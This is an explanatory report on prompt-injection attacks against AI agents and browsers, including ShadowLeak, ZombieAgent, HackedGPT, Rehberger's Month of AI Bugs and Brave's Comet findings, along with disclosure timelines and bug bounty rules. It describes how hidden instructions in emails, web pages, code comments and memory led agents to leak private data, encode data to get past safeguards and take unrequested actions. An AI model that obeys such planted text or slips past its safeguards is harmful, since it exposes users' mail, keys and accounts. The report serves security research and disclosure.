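Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. Given a question, the agent reads web pages and documents for five to thirty minutes, then writes a report. Users could also connect it to Gmail and ask it, for example, to review the day's messages about a new employee. The agent then had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because it could search private mail, read whatever strangers had sent, and open web pages.

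Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that used one email disguised as a routine message about a company restructuring. The email contained instructions, in text a person would not notice, for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in another message and open a web address containing them. Opening that address sent the data to the attacker's server. The victim only had to ask Deep Research about her inbox, even if she had never opened the email. Radware used Gmail as its example but expected the attack to work through other connected services, including Google Drive, Outlook and Teams.

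OpenAI's safeguards stopped the early attempts. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data and treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious. But it did not refuse every time, and ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what had blocked them. In the version that worked, the model first encoded the personal data, and the software handling the request no longer recognised it as personal.

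Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of the same email and puts the email's success rate at 50%, but does not identify the tester. Both figures may be right, because Radware had several variants of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. The difference is small for an attacker. If the email works half the time and five people use Deep Research on inboxes that contain it, the chance of at least one leak is about 97%, assuming the runs are independent.

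### Why the customer saw nothing

A company can look for stolen data at the gateway between its network and the internet, on its employees' laptops, and in their browsers. ShadowLeak bypassed all of these because OpenAI's servers read the mail and contacted the attacker. The targeted company's network carried only an employee's ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. Parts of ReLeak later worked in a similar way from Microsoft's servers. OpenAI already checked the addresses of images before ChatGPT displayed them, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open on its own.

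Checking the agent's answer is also an unreliable way to detect a leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a different agent on the researchers' own machines, where they could record its network traffic. Hidden instructions caused the agent to make an unintended outside request about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on its visible answer found nothing wrong. Checks on the network traffic did reveal the leaks, with no false alarms in the control runs. In ShadowLeak, only OpenAI had access to the agent's network traffic.

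As with EchoLeak, a company could search its old mail for the hostile message, but it would need a reason to look. Radware suggested removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, though it considered this a weak defence against such attacks. It preferred software that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, but a customer can't easily monitor actions that take place inside OpenAI's cloud. At the time, Radware was recruiting customers to test a product for protecting agents.

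A Radware spokesperson said the firm had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. But by Radware's own account of the attack, the firm had almost no way to detect exploitation, because the leak happened on OpenAI's servers.

### How Radware learned of the fix

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the company that handles reports for OpenAI's bug bounty. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI the next day. Radware's timeline lists the flaw as fixed in early August, with the note "No communication to us." Radware had presumably found out by trying the attack again. The Record instead reports that OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI formally acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The findings became public on 18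 September, when Insurance Journal published *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025).

The fix took six or seven weeks, which was faster than most of Microsoft's Copilot repairs. But researchers can't help check a fix if they don't know it has gone out. Before any repair, the agent had already blocked some of Radware's attempts and allowed others, so a single failed attack in August would have been little evidence that the leak was fixed.

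In mid-July, while OpenAI was still working on the flaw, it launched ChatGPT Agent, another product that could read email. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman warned that a malicious email could make the model leak data. heise online's *ShadowLeak* criticises him for not mentioning that OpenAI already had a report of such an attack, and criticises the company for not postponing the launch. The criticism of Altman is weak, because describing an open flaw in public would have helped attackers. OpenAI could have held back the email connection for a few weeks without revealing anything, so the criticism of the launch is stronger. However, heise online does not establish that Radware's email would have worked against the new agent.

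### ZombieAgent and the limits of the first fix

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could no longer add private data to them. It could still open an address exactly as it appeared in an email. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how data could leave OpenAI's servers a little at a time despite this change. If an attacker supplies many fixed addresses, the agent's choice of which ones to open can convey information.

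Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. OpenAI's fix had blocked the original method but not Radware's next one. Bugcrowd reproduced the new attack within four days. Radware had to ask for an update in October, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, the same day Infosecurity Magazine published *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

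ZombieAgent could also do more damage than ShadowLeak because, like CoSnitch, it could persist in the assistant's memory. OpenAI had partly guarded against this by preventing ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected account such as Gmail. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the mailbox. A malicious file that the user shared once could therefore plant instructions that ChatGPT followed in every later conversation. In one demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led to harmful advice. In another, the attack collected addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to them.

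OpenAI could have tested its ShadowLeak repair against the method that defeated it. In 2023, Johann Rehberger described how data could be leaked by choosing among fixed web addresses, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. That year he also reported to OpenAI and Microsoft that their chatbots could leak data through web addresses. Microsoft applied a fix in May 2023. OpenAI, which had no bug bounty when he reported the problem, added its first safeguard in December.

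OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published three weeks after ZombieAgent, describes a broader rule. A program without access to users' conversations searches the web and records the public addresses it finds. ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses in that record. For any other address, it tries another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address just invented to carry private data would not be in the record. By March 2026, OpenAI was also applying this safeguard to Deep Research.

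Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement but incomplete, because an attacker can still use pages that are already public. He suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same page repeatedly in one session, which would make a leak slower and less reliable. He also doubts that every developer at OpenAI will remember to apply the safeguard. He had previously found that ChatGPT's iPhone and Mac apps lacked an earlier version of it.

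### HackedGPT: what still worked at publication

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, describes seven flaws and attack techniques. ChatGPT had a sensible safeguard for web browsing. It opened pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or earlier conversation. A hostile page could therefore mislead SearchGPT without exposing that private data.

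Tenable got around the separation by making SearchGPT include instructions in its answer. ChatGPT, which had access to private data, then read that answer as part of the conversation and followed the instructions. Tenable also found ways to hide the instructions from the user and to save them in ChatGPT's memory. The hostile text could arrive in a comment on a blog that the user asked ChatGPT to summarise, on a website that turned up in a search, or in a link that submitted a prompt when someone clicked it. To get data out, Tenable used links from Bing, which ChatGPT trusted and some of which forward the browser to other websites.

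Tenable wrote that OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws and that several still worked in ChatGPT 5, then the latest version. As TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* points out, the firm did not say which. Its demonstrations give a partial answer. Tenable built four complete attacks and showed three of them working in ChatGPT 5:

- adding a malicious link to the summary of a blog
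- stealing private information after the user asked for a summary and sent a follow-up message
- manipulating the answer to an ordinary question through a website found by search

The theft of private information depended on the Bing links, the hidden text and the passing of instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT, so all three weaknesses still existed when Tenable demonstrated the theft. Tenable showed the memory attack only in the older ChatGPT 4o.

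Tenable had reported several of these problems almost a year earlier. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI's support staff repeatedly directed Tenable to the bug bounty, which Tenable said it could not use, before another employee accepted the report by email. Tenable then asked for an update six times between January and March 2025 and lists no reply. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), on the Bing links, records a similar series of requests. OpenAI answered some of the messages about manipulated search results, but Tenable also published *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) before any fix.

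OpenAI handled the flaw involving a prompt in a link better, partly because Tenable checked the repair. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that OpenAI announced a fix for all users on 30 April. Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked, and two days later OpenAI asked the firm for ideas. OpenAI described its new fix on Friday 11 July. Tenable had told OpenAI that it would publish the details on Monday 14 July, 90 days after its report. That August, Varonis reported the same kind of weakness in Microsoft's Copilot and called it Reprompt.

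| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing links that passed ChatGPT's safety check | 10 December 2024 | Not by publication | After 4 March 2025 | Unknown |
| Manipulated search results | 30 December 2024 | Not by publication | 24 March 2025 | Unknown |
| Instructions planted in memory | 30 December 2024 | Not by publication | After 16 March 2025 | Unknown |
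| Prompt in a link | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | Planned for 14 July 2025 | 87 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About 45 to 55 |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 |

### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser in which an agent can click and type as the user would. Without a permanent fix, a company has to keep finding attacks before criminals do, and OpenAI had trained a language model to find them.

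The attacking model writes a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the Atlas agent on it. The attacking model then receives a record of the agent's actions and reasoning, revises the instruction, and tries again. Training rewards the attacking model for successful attacks. OpenAI uses those attacks to train the agent to ignore similar instructions, and it had already released one retrained version to all Atlas users. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

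Seeing even part of ChatGPT's reasoning helped Radware find ShadowLeak. OpenAI gives its own attacker fuller reasoning records, which it withholds from outsiders, and expects this to keep its attacker ahead of them. Withholding the records hinders honest researchers as well as criminals.

The successor, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), trained alongside the models it was attacking. As those models learned to resist, it had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the contest scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side, so much of the gap may come from GPT-Red trying more times. That would still be a real advantage, because a program can keep trying after human testers stop for the day.

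OpenAI also put GPT-Red in a position closer to an outsider's. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation of it, then got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

### What the 2026 system cards report

In August 2026, OpenAI added prompt injection results to the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises the results. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect attacks, the kind that Radware used. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test scenarios, so they do not measure a particular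 user's chance of losing data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's methods both to train the model and to test it.

The same card includes a test by an outside company, Gray Swan, based on 1,810 attacks from its public contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare these figures with OpenAI's own, suppose that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is then

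1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

which gives a *p* of about 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this rough calculation, the new model is about three and a half times as resistant to Gray Swan's attacks, compared with eighteen times for OpenAI's. The two tests cover different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the model learned to resist GPT-Red's habits in particular. Gray Swan's attacks also came from contests held before GPT-6 Astra's release, and someone who adapted them to the new model might succeed more often.

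The card omits an older test, "Connectors", because recent models almost always pass it. Connectors is OpenAI's name for ChatGPT's links to services such as Gmail, so judging by the name, this was the test closest to ShadowLeak. An easy test does little to distinguish strong models, but keeping it would have let readers notice if a later model got worse.

ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model, which outsiders have trouble assessing. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested both ChatGPT and a model reached directly through OpenAI's developer service. The model on its own leaked data in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked in none of 48. That result is encouraging, but by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also could not tell which safeguard stopped the attack, so outsiders cannot predict whether the attack will still fail after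 the next update to ChatGPT.

### What each side can find

OpenAI's staff can test an agent before anyone connects a mailbox to it, whereas Radware and Tenable could start only once the public was exposed. Staff can also search the company's logs for earlier victims, retrain the model, and study attacks that criminals are trying on users. An outside researcher with an ordinary account will struggle to compete with GPT-Red at finding new wordings that mislead a model.

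But many of the weaknesses in these cases were in the software around the model. ChatGPT treated Bing's forwarding links as safe, submitted a prompt from a link without asking, and restricted memory when actions came in one order but not the other. OpenAI says its automated attacks also expose problems outside the model, but a program rewarded for misleading an agent in a simulator may never encounter a fault that exists only in the finished website or app. Tenable found such faults by using the product and examining how its parts fitted together.

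Outsiders also have less reason to accept that a flaw is fixed. OpenAI believed it had fixed the prompt-in-a-link flaw for everyone, but Tenable showed within a week that it had not. An internal team could run the same check, but its employer decides whether to tell the public about a failure. OpenAI's December post describes one successful attack in detail but doesn't say how many flaws its attacker had found in total.

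A more useful figure would be the share of outsiders' reported flaws that OpenAI had already found. If outsiders reported 20 flaws in a year and OpenAI already knew of 15, its own testing would be catching about three quarters of the flaws that outsiders can find. The share for all flaws would probably be lower, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. OpenAI could publish this number without describing any attack, and it may already have the records, since the staff of a bug bounty program have to check whether each report is a duplicate.

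## Publishing before a fix: the Month of AI Bugs and the AI browsers

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published 29 posts about security weaknesses in AI tools on his blog, Embrace The Red. More than half described flaws that the vendor had not confirmed fixing. The same month, Brave published an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, that Perplexity had not completely stopped. Aim, Varonis and Cato waited for Microsoft to fix the flaws they had found in Copilot before publishing. Whether Rehberger and Brave helped users by not waiting depends on what users, vendors and attackers gained from the posts.

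### What the vendors had fixed

Most of the products in Rehberger's series, the Month of AI Bugs, were coding agents, which write software for a developer and can run commands on a computer. These agents often have access to private source code and to the keys that programs use to sign in to other services. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger says his main purpose is to raise awareness. On the series' website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he adds that he wants to expose unresponsive vendors so that they act sooner.

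Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists posts on 15 products. Six had fixes by publication: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Amp, and Amazon's Q Developer and Kiro. Seven had no confirmed fix: ChatGPT, Devin, OpenHands, Google's Jules, Windsurf, Manus and Cline. The other two, ChatGPT Codex and an Anthropic tool that gives models access to files, are not in either count. Some products had several posts, so there are ten posts on the products with fixes and fifteen on those with no confirmed fix.

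The table gives the main flaws with known reporting dates. Where there was no fix, the last column counts the days until Rehberger published.

| Product | Reported | Position at publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Fixed 6 June | 11 |
| Amazon Q Developer (running commands) | 4 July 2025 | Fixed 17 July | 13 |
| Amazon Q Developer (leaking keys) | 5 July 2025 | Fixed 29 July | 24 |
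| Cursor | 30 June 2025 | Fixed 29 July | 29 |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | Fixed 12 August | 44 |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer | About 83 |
| Google Jules | 21 May 2025 | Not fully fixed | 84 |
| Manus | 1 June 2025 | Vendor replied, fix unclear | About 85 |
| Cline | 29 May 2025 | No fix | About 90 |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer | 122 |
| OpenHands | 13 March 2025 | No fix | 149 |
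| ChatGPT | October 2024 | No answer about a fix | 274 to 304 |

Cursor's fix did not cover every form of the problem. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, the editor could leak data through images inside diagrams, and the company released a fix in version 1.3. In October, *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, described a leak through images in the same kind of diagram, affecting versions up to 1.6.

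Amazon Web Services (AWS) quickly fixed a flaw Rehberger had found but disputed its importance. The flaw let Amazon Q, a coding extension with over a million downloads, run any command on a developer's computer without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, AWS asked him to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE identifier. The day before he published, AWS decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". That reason is hard to accept because the compromise was the result of the attack. In Rehberger's demonstration, the developer only had to ask the agent to explain a file from a downloaded project. Microsoft assigned a CVE to the flaw with the same effect in GitHub Copilot.

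### ChatGPT's record of past conversations

The series began with a threat to private chats. OpenAI's software gives ChatGPT material from a user's recent conversations so that it can refer to them. Rehberger's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how a hostile web page or PDF could make ChatGPT put that material into the address of an image.

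OpenAI's safeguard for image addresses allowed a Microsoft cloud domain where any customer can rent storage and read a log of incoming requests. An attacker could therefore rent storage there and find the stolen conversations in the log.

Rehberger had reported this gap and several others in October 2024. While he waited, ChatGPT gained access to users' old chats. An attacker could already steal what a user wrote in future chats, and could now steal the old ones too.

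He had already seen that OpenAI responded better to a complete demonstration. In May 2024 he reported that an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he showed that a planted memory could keep leaking data in later conversations, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

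In the month before publication, Rehberger asked OpenAI several times about his October 2024 report and received no update. He had noticed changes to the safeguard, so OpenAI may have been working on it. He published on 1 August but left out the exact hidden instructions. Three months later, Tenable showed that Bing links could still get past the same safeguard. OpenAI described its broader rule for web addresses in January 2026, about fifteen months after Rehberger's report.

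### Windsurf's silence

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger shows that a comment in someone else's source code could make the agent read a developer's secret keys and send them out by opening a web address or loading an image. Neither action required the developer's approval.

Windsurf acknowledged Rehberger's report within a few days but then ignored his questions about a fix. The company had recently lost its chief executive and core team members, which may explain the silence. Rehberger published his findings after about twelve weeks, again without the working instructions. Windsurf then told him that it would work on fixes but gave no date.

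The security firm HiddenLayer also had trouble getting a response from Windsurf about a similar leak. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) reports that the firm wrote to Windsurf on 1 August and 14 August and still had no response on 18 September, four weeks after Rehberger's post. HiddenLayer published its findings on 17 October, including hidden text from its own test. Rehberger's decision to withhold his instructions had therefore protected Windsurf's users for about eight weeks at most.

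Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes a similar leak in a Google code editor, through a web-reading tool with the same name as Windsurf's.

### Brave and Comet

An AI browser includes an agent that can read web pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that the Comet browser could follow instructions hidden in a page that the user asked it to summarise. An attacker could write the instructions in white text on a white background, so the user might see nothing unusual. According to PPC Land, the data at risk included passwords and one-time codes. Brave warned that an attacker might also reach the user's email.

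According to the timeline in ToolsLib's *AI Security*, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity introduced an incomplete fix two days later. A test on 13 August appeared to confirm the patch, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped the attack.

The mistaken confirmation is understandable, because an attack can fail many times in a row and still work occasionally. If an attack still worked one time in ten after a partial fix, a tester would have to see 29 consecutive failures before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the wording tested. Brave's retests were still useful, because without them Perplexity might have considered the problem fixed on 27 July.

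In October, Brave reported that Comet could also follow instructions hidden in images as text too faint for a person to notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers." Brave gave the example of a user who is signed in to a bank or email account and asks for a summary of a Reddit post.

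Other researchers kept finding problems in this category. Zenity disclosed its PleaseFix findings on AI browsers in March 2026, and Manifold reported a finding on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, in July.

### What users could do with the warning

Researchers who publish unfixed flaws argue that doing so lets users protect themselves. This argument is strongest for people who haven't chosen a product yet. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to Devin, and his Embrace The Red post *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* advises against giving it sensitive data or connecting it to a company network without understanding the risks. A company could act on that advice before buying Devin.

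Existing users had fewer good options. In Embrace The Red's *Cline*, Rehberger suggests requiring approval before the agent reads files but concedes that this does not help once a secret is in the conversation. Windsurf users could have turned off automatic execution, but HiddenLayer found that its attack worked even with that setting off. In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard published an unfixed Cursor flaw in *Cursor 0day* and told people to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment.

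Most of this advice amounts to using the product less. It reaches people who follow security news, and people who ask Comet to summarise a page probably don't follow it.

Publication was more clearly useful for Amazon Q, where a fix existed but users did not know they needed it. Amazon Q runs on the developer's own computer, so an old version remains vulnerable until the developer updates it. Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* that AWS told him it planned no public advisory. AWS issued one on 7 October, about seven weeks after his posts. In that advisory, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS refers to the posts by title, tells customers which versions to install and thanks the researchers. AWS probably would not have written it if Rehberger had kept quiet.

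### Whether publicity moved the vendors

OpenHands, a coding agent from All Hands AI, is a good test because Rehberger pressed for a response both privately and publicly. In Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, he writes that the agent could leak a token for a developer's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. He reported this privately on 13 March 2025 and received no answer. On 30 March he complained in a public ticket that nobody was reviewing security reports, and someone promised to look. His inquiries in June and July went unanswered.

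He received a reply on 9 August, the day he published, although he notes that an email he had sent the day before may have prompted it. Five days later, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025) appeared on the OpenHands blog, explaining the danger and discussing ways to reduce it, which five months of private reporting had not prompted.

Publicity was less effective with Cline. After 35 days without a response, Rehberger opened a public ticket there too. The project closed it the same day but did not discuss a fix, and the leak still existed when he published in August.

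These examples suggest that publicity can get a vendor's attention but may not lead to a fix. They also don't show how often the vendors would have acted without it. All Hands AI and Windsurf may have been close to answering, and Rehberger chose when to publish partly based on which vendors had not responded.

### What attackers gained

The objection to publishing is that criminals read the same posts. Rehberger therefore withheld the working attack instructions for ChatGPT, Windsurf and Cline. He was less careful with OpenHands, publishing the instructions that leaked the token before the flaw was fixed. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) repeated those instructions.

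An attacker may not have needed the published details, since anyone who had followed the subject could have tried the same attacks. In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, Rehberger says he tested Amp with an old demonstration and "it happened to just work". For a second attack on OpenHands, he reused one he had written for Anthropic's computer-use agent and changed only the program the agent downloaded, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*.

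Other people were finding the same flaws. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the one in GitHub Copilot, and Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* credits two other researchers who found it independently. This supports Google's old argument that secrecy often protects the vendor more than the user.

Finding such flaws no longer takes much skill, either. Claude Code normally asked permission before running a command, except for those on a list that Anthropic considered harmless. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger describes giving this list to Claude, which picked out several commands that could send data to an outside server. ChatGPT did the same for him with Amazon Q, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*.

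However, the ease of reusing attacks is also a reason against publishing. If an attack on one agent works on another with little change, a detailed post exposes users of other agents whose vendors have had no warning. Withholding the exact wording does little to protect them, because an attacker mainly needs the idea. A researcher who finds a new way to steal data through one product should therefore consider which others have the same weakness before publishing, even if the first vendor has already fixed it.

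Nobody knows whether criminals used Rehberger's posts. Stolen data would have left from developers' computers or vendors' servers, where he could not see it.

### Researchers' conflicts of interest

Brave competed with Perplexity in browsers and was developing its own browsing agent, Leo. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reports that Brave began examining its competitors because of its work on Leo. Chaikin and Sahib disclosed that work at the start of their post.

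PPC Land reports that several research organisations found serious flaws in Comet between August and October 2025, so Brave is not the only source for the finding. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect which products a company tests and when it publishes than whether its findings are accurate. Brave published 26 days after reporting the flaw. That was reasonable if it believed the patch worked, but a company with no rival product might have tested for longer first.

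Brave's claim that all AI browsers are at risk is more credible than a claim about Comet alone, because it includes the kind of product Brave was building. It also suits a company that wants customers to see it as more cautious than its competitors. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations for the Atlas browser. That is difficult to check, since OpenAI's staff could have reached the same ideas independently.

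HiddenLayer, Mindgard and Zenity sell protection for AI systems, so readers can usefully check whether the remedies these firms recommend are ones they sell. Mindgard's advice on Cursor includes a sandbox that Microsoft supplies with Windows, which counts in its favor.

Willison calls Rehberger an independent researcher, but Rehberger too benefits from attention, and he was speaking at several conferences that August. However, he had planned to present the OpenHands leak in a March keynote and removed it because there was no fix. Giving up some publicity to protect users is better evidence of his motives than any statement of purpose.

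Vendors also have interests that affect how they describe a flaw. AWS wrote in its advisory that the attack on Amazon Q requires "intentional access to a malicious file". The developer opens the file intentionally but does not know it is malicious.

### A deadline for flaws without a complete fix

Rehberger justified publishing several of his posts by citing the custom of waiting 90 days or more after reporting a flaw, though he did not follow it strictly. He published his three posts on Jules 74 to 84 days after reporting the flaws they described. Google had asked to see the posts in advance, and he sent them a week before publishing but had heard nothing further about a fix.

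The custom assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw and needs time to do so. Willison suspected that most of the unfixed flaws couldn't be repaired without making the tool much less useful. That is plausible for Devin, which had unrestricted internet access by default. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* explains that Devin could send data out with ordinary commands or through its browser. A developer may want Devin to have both.

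But it does not explain most of the delays. All seven products without a confirmed fix could leak data through images. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, Rehberger calls this problem easy to fix, and Sourcegraph quickly fixed it in Amp. A vendor that leaves such a leak open for 90 days has probably given it a low priority.

The dates in the table also support this. Vendors either fixed a flaw within 44 days or had not confirmed a fix after about twelve weeks. The sample is small, and the flaws reported in late June and July were too recent by August to show a longer repair time. OpenAI and Microsoft also took 80 days or more for some of the repairs described earlier. Even so, a 45-day deadline would have done very little harm to the vendors in Rehberger's series.

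Waiting can also be more dangerous for agents than for ordinary software, because the model may become better at following the attacker's instructions. In February 2024, Rehberger reported that Google's Gemini models could read characters that do not appear on a screen. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* that the models were less capable then, but Gemini 2.5 frequently followed the hidden text. Jules, which uses Gemini, had the same weakness 18 months after his first report. Sourcegraph repaired the flaw by cleaning the text before the model read it, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, and OpenAI removed the characters for all its models.

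Vendors have no comparable repair for hidden instructions in ordinary words, as the repeated fixes to Comet illustrate. For that problem, a 45- or 90-day deadline would be more useful if it required an explanation instead of a complete repair. The vendor would have to say which routes for stealing data it had blocked, which remained open and what users should avoid.

AWS came close to this with Kiro, its code editor. Rehberger's attack could run commands without permission in both of Kiro's modes, Supervised and Autopilot. AWS said in its advisory that the updated version asks for confirmation in Supervised mode. A careful reader can infer that Autopilot still does not ask, and decide whether to use it on a stranger's code.

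## Bug bounty rules: what companies accept and pay for

AWS fixed the flaw that let Amazon Q run commands on a developer's computer, but it would not treat the flaw as a vulnerability. That decision matters as much as the repair to a researcher who hopes to earn money, because companies pay only for reports that fit their bug bounty rules. The rules may also restrict what the researcher can publish. Software companies first wrote these rules for faults in code, and the makers of agents have had to decide how to classify attacks that mislead a model.

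### Whether a leak through hidden instructions counts

When hidden instructions make an agent send out someone's email, the vendor can classify the incident as a security flaw, because private data left the system, or as a safety problem, because the model behaved badly without any error in the code. The classification determines which team reads the report and whether the vendor pays a bounty for it.

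In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful problems that may not meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. It explicitly covers attacks in which an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and leak the user's sensitive information, as long as the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from the safety and security programmes sort the reports and can move them between the two. That should help with cases like Rehberger's report on false memories, which OpenAI closed in 2024 as a safety issue. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

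The 50% rule saves staff from chasing attacks they can't reproduce, but it measures danger poorly. An email that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet it would leak data from about ten of every hundred inboxes in which an agent read it. ShadowLeak would have been borderline, since OpenAI put that email's success rate at exactly 50%. An attack with that true rate would fail a ten-run test, by succeeding fewer than five times, about 38% of the time. OpenAI's announcement does not give a number of runs.

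Google offers more, with its AI reward programme paying up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from its flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 for other products, according to SecurityWeek. The highest basic award, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, in which hidden instructions make the AI summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

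Those sums are maximums, and typical payments have been much lower. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists more than 140 reports on the company's generative AI products in the first year and just over $50,000 in rewards. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change. If Google paid only for those, the average payment was a little over $2,000.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its current public bounty replaced an earlier reporting programme on 7 May 2026. Under the rules of that date, the bounty is for finding "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with what the model says, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). The rules do not mention prompt injection. A leak of private data through Claude's web tool could be covered or excluded, since the model makes the mistake but the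 tool sends the data.

Rehberger had run into this division before the May rules. In March 2026 he reported a way to manipulate Claude's memory, and Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue. According to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, someone encouraged him to send it to a separate address for model problems, where he never got a response. The May rules direct researchers to the same address.

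Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that extracts detailed, harmful biological information across a wide range of questions. An attack that steals the contents of a user's mailbox would not qualify.

In practice, Microsoft has treated leaks through hidden instructions as vulnerabilities. It rated one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot critical. It also assigned a CVE, which carries no payment, to a flaw in GitHub Copilot after AWS had refused to assign one to the corresponding flaw in Amazon Q.

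| Programme | Leak through hidden instructions | Main exclusions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
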